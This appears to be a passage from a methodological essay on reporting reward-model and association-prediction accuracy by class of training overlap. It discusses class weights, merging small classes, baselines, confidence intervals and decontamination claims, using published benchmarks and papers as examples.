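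When classes are based on what models find difficult, the model being evaluated shouldn't help define them. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of 10,198 finance questions, defines difficulty by the results of 17 models, but when it reports one model's accuracy by difficulty, it recalculates the classes from the other 16. The class weights also depend on how the models' results are averaged. Under three ways of averaging all 17, the hard class contained between 1,347 and 1,727 questions, or 13% to 17% of the set.

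A merging rule should depend only on sample size and on how the classes are defined. One such rule is to merge any class that has fewer than 50 prompts with the class for the other quality gap in the same overlap group. In the example, this combines the first two lines into "prompt seen, any gap", which has a weight of 10% and an accuracy of 90% (interval 82–94%) on 110 pairs from 55 prompts. The merged accuracy reflects the 4-to-1 mix of clear and close pairs in this population, so readers whose populations have more close pairs can no longer adjust it to their own mix.

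Even small classes shouldn't be merged if the same bias helps in one and hurts in the other. RM-Bench has 284 prompts where the correct response is a refusal and 157 harmless ones where it is a real answer, according to Wang, Donoway and Murfet. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, but a passable 64% on all the safety prompts together. A catch-all "other" class carries the same risk. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) criticizes the habit of dropping small groups or pooling unlike ones. It fits a regression that uses data from related groups, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This seems worth trying for pair classes too, but the evaluator should label those estimates as model-based.

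If no pairs in a class have labels, the table should still include a row for that class, marked "untested". Without that row, readers could assume that the overall accuracy covers the class.

### Per-class tables in published work

*An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2019) applies Park and Marcotte's classes to a neural network for yeast proteins. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from the paper's figures for accuracy, recall and specificity (the share of non-interacting pairs that the network classifies correctly).

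| Proteins also in the training pairs | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of test pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94.5% | 0.98 | 49% |
| One | 78.5% | 0.88 | 55% |
| Neither | 72.7% | 0.71 | 71% |

The abstract gives only the ordinary cross-validation accuracy for yeast, 94.78%, which is almost the same as the accuracy on the easiest class. Reporting the three classes separately is more informative, but the table omits pair counts, population shares, intervals and a baseline. A program that always predicted an interaction would score about 71% in the bottom class, so 72.7% is barely above that, and the network recognized only 40% of the non-interacting pairs there. The published rates are consistent with a bottom class of 187 pairs, or a multiple of that. With 187 pairs, the interval would run from about 66% to 79%, even without allowing for shared proteins.

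The same study reports 100% accuracy on five other sets of proteins. These sets contain only interacting pairs, so a program that always predicts an interaction would also score 100%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity*, applied the four-class version to pairs of a microRNA (a short molecule that helps regulate genes) and a disease. They call the class accuracies "reliable" but show them only in a figure. The text gives one overall AUROC, 0.845, and no class results, counts or shares, so a reader can't calculate a total for another population.

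A baseline column would help in all such tables. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) tested baselines that used only how often each drug or protein had interacted in the training data. These did about as well as advanced models on ordinary test sets, but fell close to chance when each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative test pairs. The advanced drug-target model also declined sharply on the balanced pairs. For response pairs, a comparable baseline would always choose the response whose generator won more often in training. If it scored 70% in a class where the reward model scored 74%, the reward model's result would be much less impressive than it looks alone.

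The RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues are more complete. They include the number of prompts in each domain, the source of the labels and every model's score by domain. The main results table has no intervals, however, and these would be wide for the smaller domains. On precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9%. That is a difference of seven prompts, and the interval for the Skywork score alone runs from about 59% to 73%. The domain sizes reflect how the benchmark was built, so they are not class weights for any particular use. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 common evaluations of language models, but this does not show which prompts a given reward model saw in training.

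### Overlap and class weights in recent reports

Recent reward-model reports often mention training overlap, but they usually describe removing it rather than dividing the results by it. *LegalRewardBench*, for instance, filters out training examples that are very similar to its test set. *JudgePanel* (2026) goes further than most by stating that its training data shares no responses, as well as no prompts, with any of its test sets. However, its training pairs and the human votes in PPE, one of its test sets, both come from Chatbot Arena, so many of those test pairs probably belong to the class with new prompts but known generators.

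Training data described as "decontaminated" can also still overlap with the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this label to the RewardBench score of a Skywork model whose developers had removed 4,957 overlapping training pairs, but the cleaned data still contained the 445 matching prompts mentioned earlier. That number is more useful to readers than the label, particularly because other developers reuse such datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

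*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid contamination by choosing benchmarks that came out at most a month before its base model. The base model is then less likely to have seen the benchmarks, but a new benchmark can contain old prompts. *GRAM* (2025) comes closest to reporting by overlap, with separate results for a test set from the same source as its training data and for two from other sources. Those sources also differ in subject and kinds of response, so the difference in accuracy combines several effects.

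Papers very rarely seem to weight classes for a stated use. The main table of *Diffusion Reward Models* gives a score for each of six test sets and their unweighted average, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* does the same with seven. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also averages over its test classes, and recommends keeping them about equal in size to avoid bias, so their sizes don't reflect how common such pairs are in use.

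### When readers need one number

A single headline number is useful alongside the per-class table, because leaderboards have to rank models, developers have to choose one, and most readers won't study seven lines for each candidate. Any such number weights the classes somehow, so the evaluator might as well choose the weights openly. Population-weighted accuracy is the natural choice, as long as the population is reported next to it.

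If model A beats model B in every class, A wins under any class weights, so one number is enough. If the two models lead in different classes, the evaluator can report the class mix at which they tie, which was 62.5% clear pairs in the earlier example.

In other cases, a second number adds useful information in little space. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a computer-using agent has done its task, reports accuracy on both the full set and a hard set, which consists mostly of cases on which annotators disagreed. The results of the invented evaluation above could be reported in one sentence: "80.8% (79–83%) on pairs from September's prompts, but 58% (54–62%) on close pairs with a new generator."
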